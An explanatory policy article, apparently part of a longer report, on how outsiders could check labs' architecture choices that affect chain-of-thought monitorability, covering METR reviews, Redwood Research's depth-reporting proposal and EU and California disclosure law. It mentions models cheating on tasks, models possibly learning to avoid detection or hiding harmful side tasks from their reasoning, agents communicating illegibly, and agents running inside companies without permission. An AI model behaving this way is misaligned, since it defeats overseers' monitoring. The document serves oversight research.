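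METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see, because if OpenAI could catch ordinary cheating, it would probably also catch something worse. METR attributed this visibility partly to OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. The open misbehaviour is weak evidence that OpenAI follows this practice, because a model penalised for candour would probably hide more.

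This kind of evidence disappears as models improve. METR wrote that it might become more worried if the next model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the question, and evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Verified reports of depth

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research published a plan to give outsiders some of the missing information. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asks AI companies to report regularly on the opaque serial depth of their models and to have a third party verify the figures. To protect trade secrets, a company could give the depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. It would publish its method of calculation so that others could apply it to open models.

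The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that nobody outside has used. Redwood's reasons are that researchers need time to study new architectures and that a company can drop a design more easily before investing heavily in it.

Including prototypes could also reveal something about what a company gave up. Larkfield, the invented company that released a readable model and kept a cheaper, opaque one to itself, would have to count both. It might report that its released model is 1.2 times as deep as a certain open model and that its deepest prototype is 300 times as deep. Outsiders would then learn that Larkfield had a real alternative, but not why it held that alternative back. The prototype might have been unreliable or too slow.

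Redwood also asks companies to measure how much a new design improves a model's abilities without a CoT, compared with its abilities overall, and to test whether they can prompt or train the model to carry out a harmful side task without revealing it in its CoT. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. If they confirmed that an unreleased design was more capable than the released one and much harder to monitor, that would be good evidence that the company had sacrificed capability to keep its model easier to monitor.

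Each company would also publish a policy explaining how it weighs performance against monitorability, which architectures it considers risky, roughly how many researchers and how much computing it devotes to them, and what evidence would change its mind. A policy can't prove a motive, but it commits the company to a reason before it makes a decision. If the company later released a much deeper model without the evidence it had said it would need, outsiders could see the contradiction.

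Depth is a good subject for such reports because it is hard to get wrong by accident. Redwood says that ordinary AI models can already estimate it reasonably well from the details of the architecture. But a depth report would not have exposed OpenAI's grading error, because grading doesn't change the depth. It could also miss agents that pass internal numbers to one another, which may add little depth but let them communicate in ways people can't read. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose such communication separately.

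### Reviewers, interviews and whistleblowers

METR has already tried a form of outside review with much more access than usual. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and a wide range of private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR was studying whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission, so it did not set out to examine design choices. A similar review could examine them, and would mostly reveal what a company had done.

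No company could veto the public report of the four-company study, so the companies also had less power over the result than in METR's earlier work. In that earlier work, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on private information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

But any company could withdraw from the study without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing details highly relevant. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR depends on good relations with the companies, which can manage without METR. One reader thought this admission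 might be the most important part of the report.

Redwood suggests that a reviewer could verify a depth report without seeing the architecture. The reviewer would interview employees, who would also have a way to report false figures to the reviewer. This could work well for architecture because many engineers must know roughly how a model is built, and a company that lied would need all of them to keep quiet.

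Interviews are also the best available way to learn about motives. A reviewer could ask several people separately which designs the team considered and why it dropped them, then compare their answers with the launch post. The answers might differ without anyone lying, since colleagues often support the same decision for different reasons. Messages and test results from when the decision was made would help, but Redwood's proposal does not include access to them.

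Interviews and whistleblowers cannot reveal a mistake that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic's leaks went unnoticed for several models. To check whether a company follows its rule against grading the CoT, a reviewer would have to test the reward code, or at least watch the company's staff test it.

### What the law requires labs to disclose

European and Californian law already require some disclosure. The EU's rules go much further into design, but mostly for the benefit of officials:

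| Information | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Type of architecture | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model | Not required |
| Reasons for the main design and training choices | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Not required |
| New architectures, or a less legible CoT | AI Office, around the time the model goes on sale | Not required |
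| Results of risk assessments | AI Office in full; the public sometimes, in summary | The public, in summary |
| Designs the company rejected | Not required | Not required |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires their developers to document each model's architecture and key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". As written, this requirement covers both what a company did and why.

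The standard template, the *Model Documentation Form*, recommends about 20 words for the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. A company could use that description for a looped transformer without mentioning the loops. The form recommends about 100 words for the model's design, including the reasons for it, and about 200 for how and why the company made its main training decisions. Officials can ask for these explanations but have to keep them confidential. The AI Office can also ask how much computing the training took, but the form has no separate entry for the amount used in reinforcement learning, which is the figure Redwood's reviewer was missing.

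Companies with the most powerful models can make fuller commitments by signing the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each of these models that describes its architecture and training in general terms and explains how they differ from those of its other models. The report must also cover changes that affect the wider risks, such as a new architecture that makes models substantially more capable or efficient, or a chain of thought that people find harder to read. A signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must supply the information about these changes without delay. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the architecture.

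If the press accounts of Astra are right, its looping seems to be just the kind of change the code is meant to cover. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release. European officials may therefore be able to find out what outside researchers have had to guess. The public might not learn any of it, because signatories publish only a summary, without sensitive commercial information, and only where it is needed to deal with the risks.

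The code also gives independent evaluators a stronger position than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the CoTs, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. A company normally can't delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The evaluators could measure how monitorable a model is, but they would not see how the company trained it.

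These rules mostly don't cover abandoned designs, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before a release. A lab that built an opaque model and decided not to sell it would not have to tell the AI Office about it. If the lab wanted credit for the decision, it could mention the model when explaining why it chose the design it sold.

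The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a quantity that companies seldom publish. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new model, covering basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played. The report does not have to include the architecture or the training method. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which the office keeps confidential.

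The law could still make a lab's voluntary statements more reliable, because it forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. If a lab cited CoT monitoring as one of its protections and lied about keeping graders away from the CoT, it might be breaking the law. A half-truth could also count as misleading. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect a lab that hadn't noticed the CoT was reaching its graders.

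California also protects employees who report problems to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken this law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who knew only that the company had doubled the number of loops in its next model could hardly claim to have such cause. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had also told the public, in its account of how it manages catastrophic risk, that the number had stayed the same.
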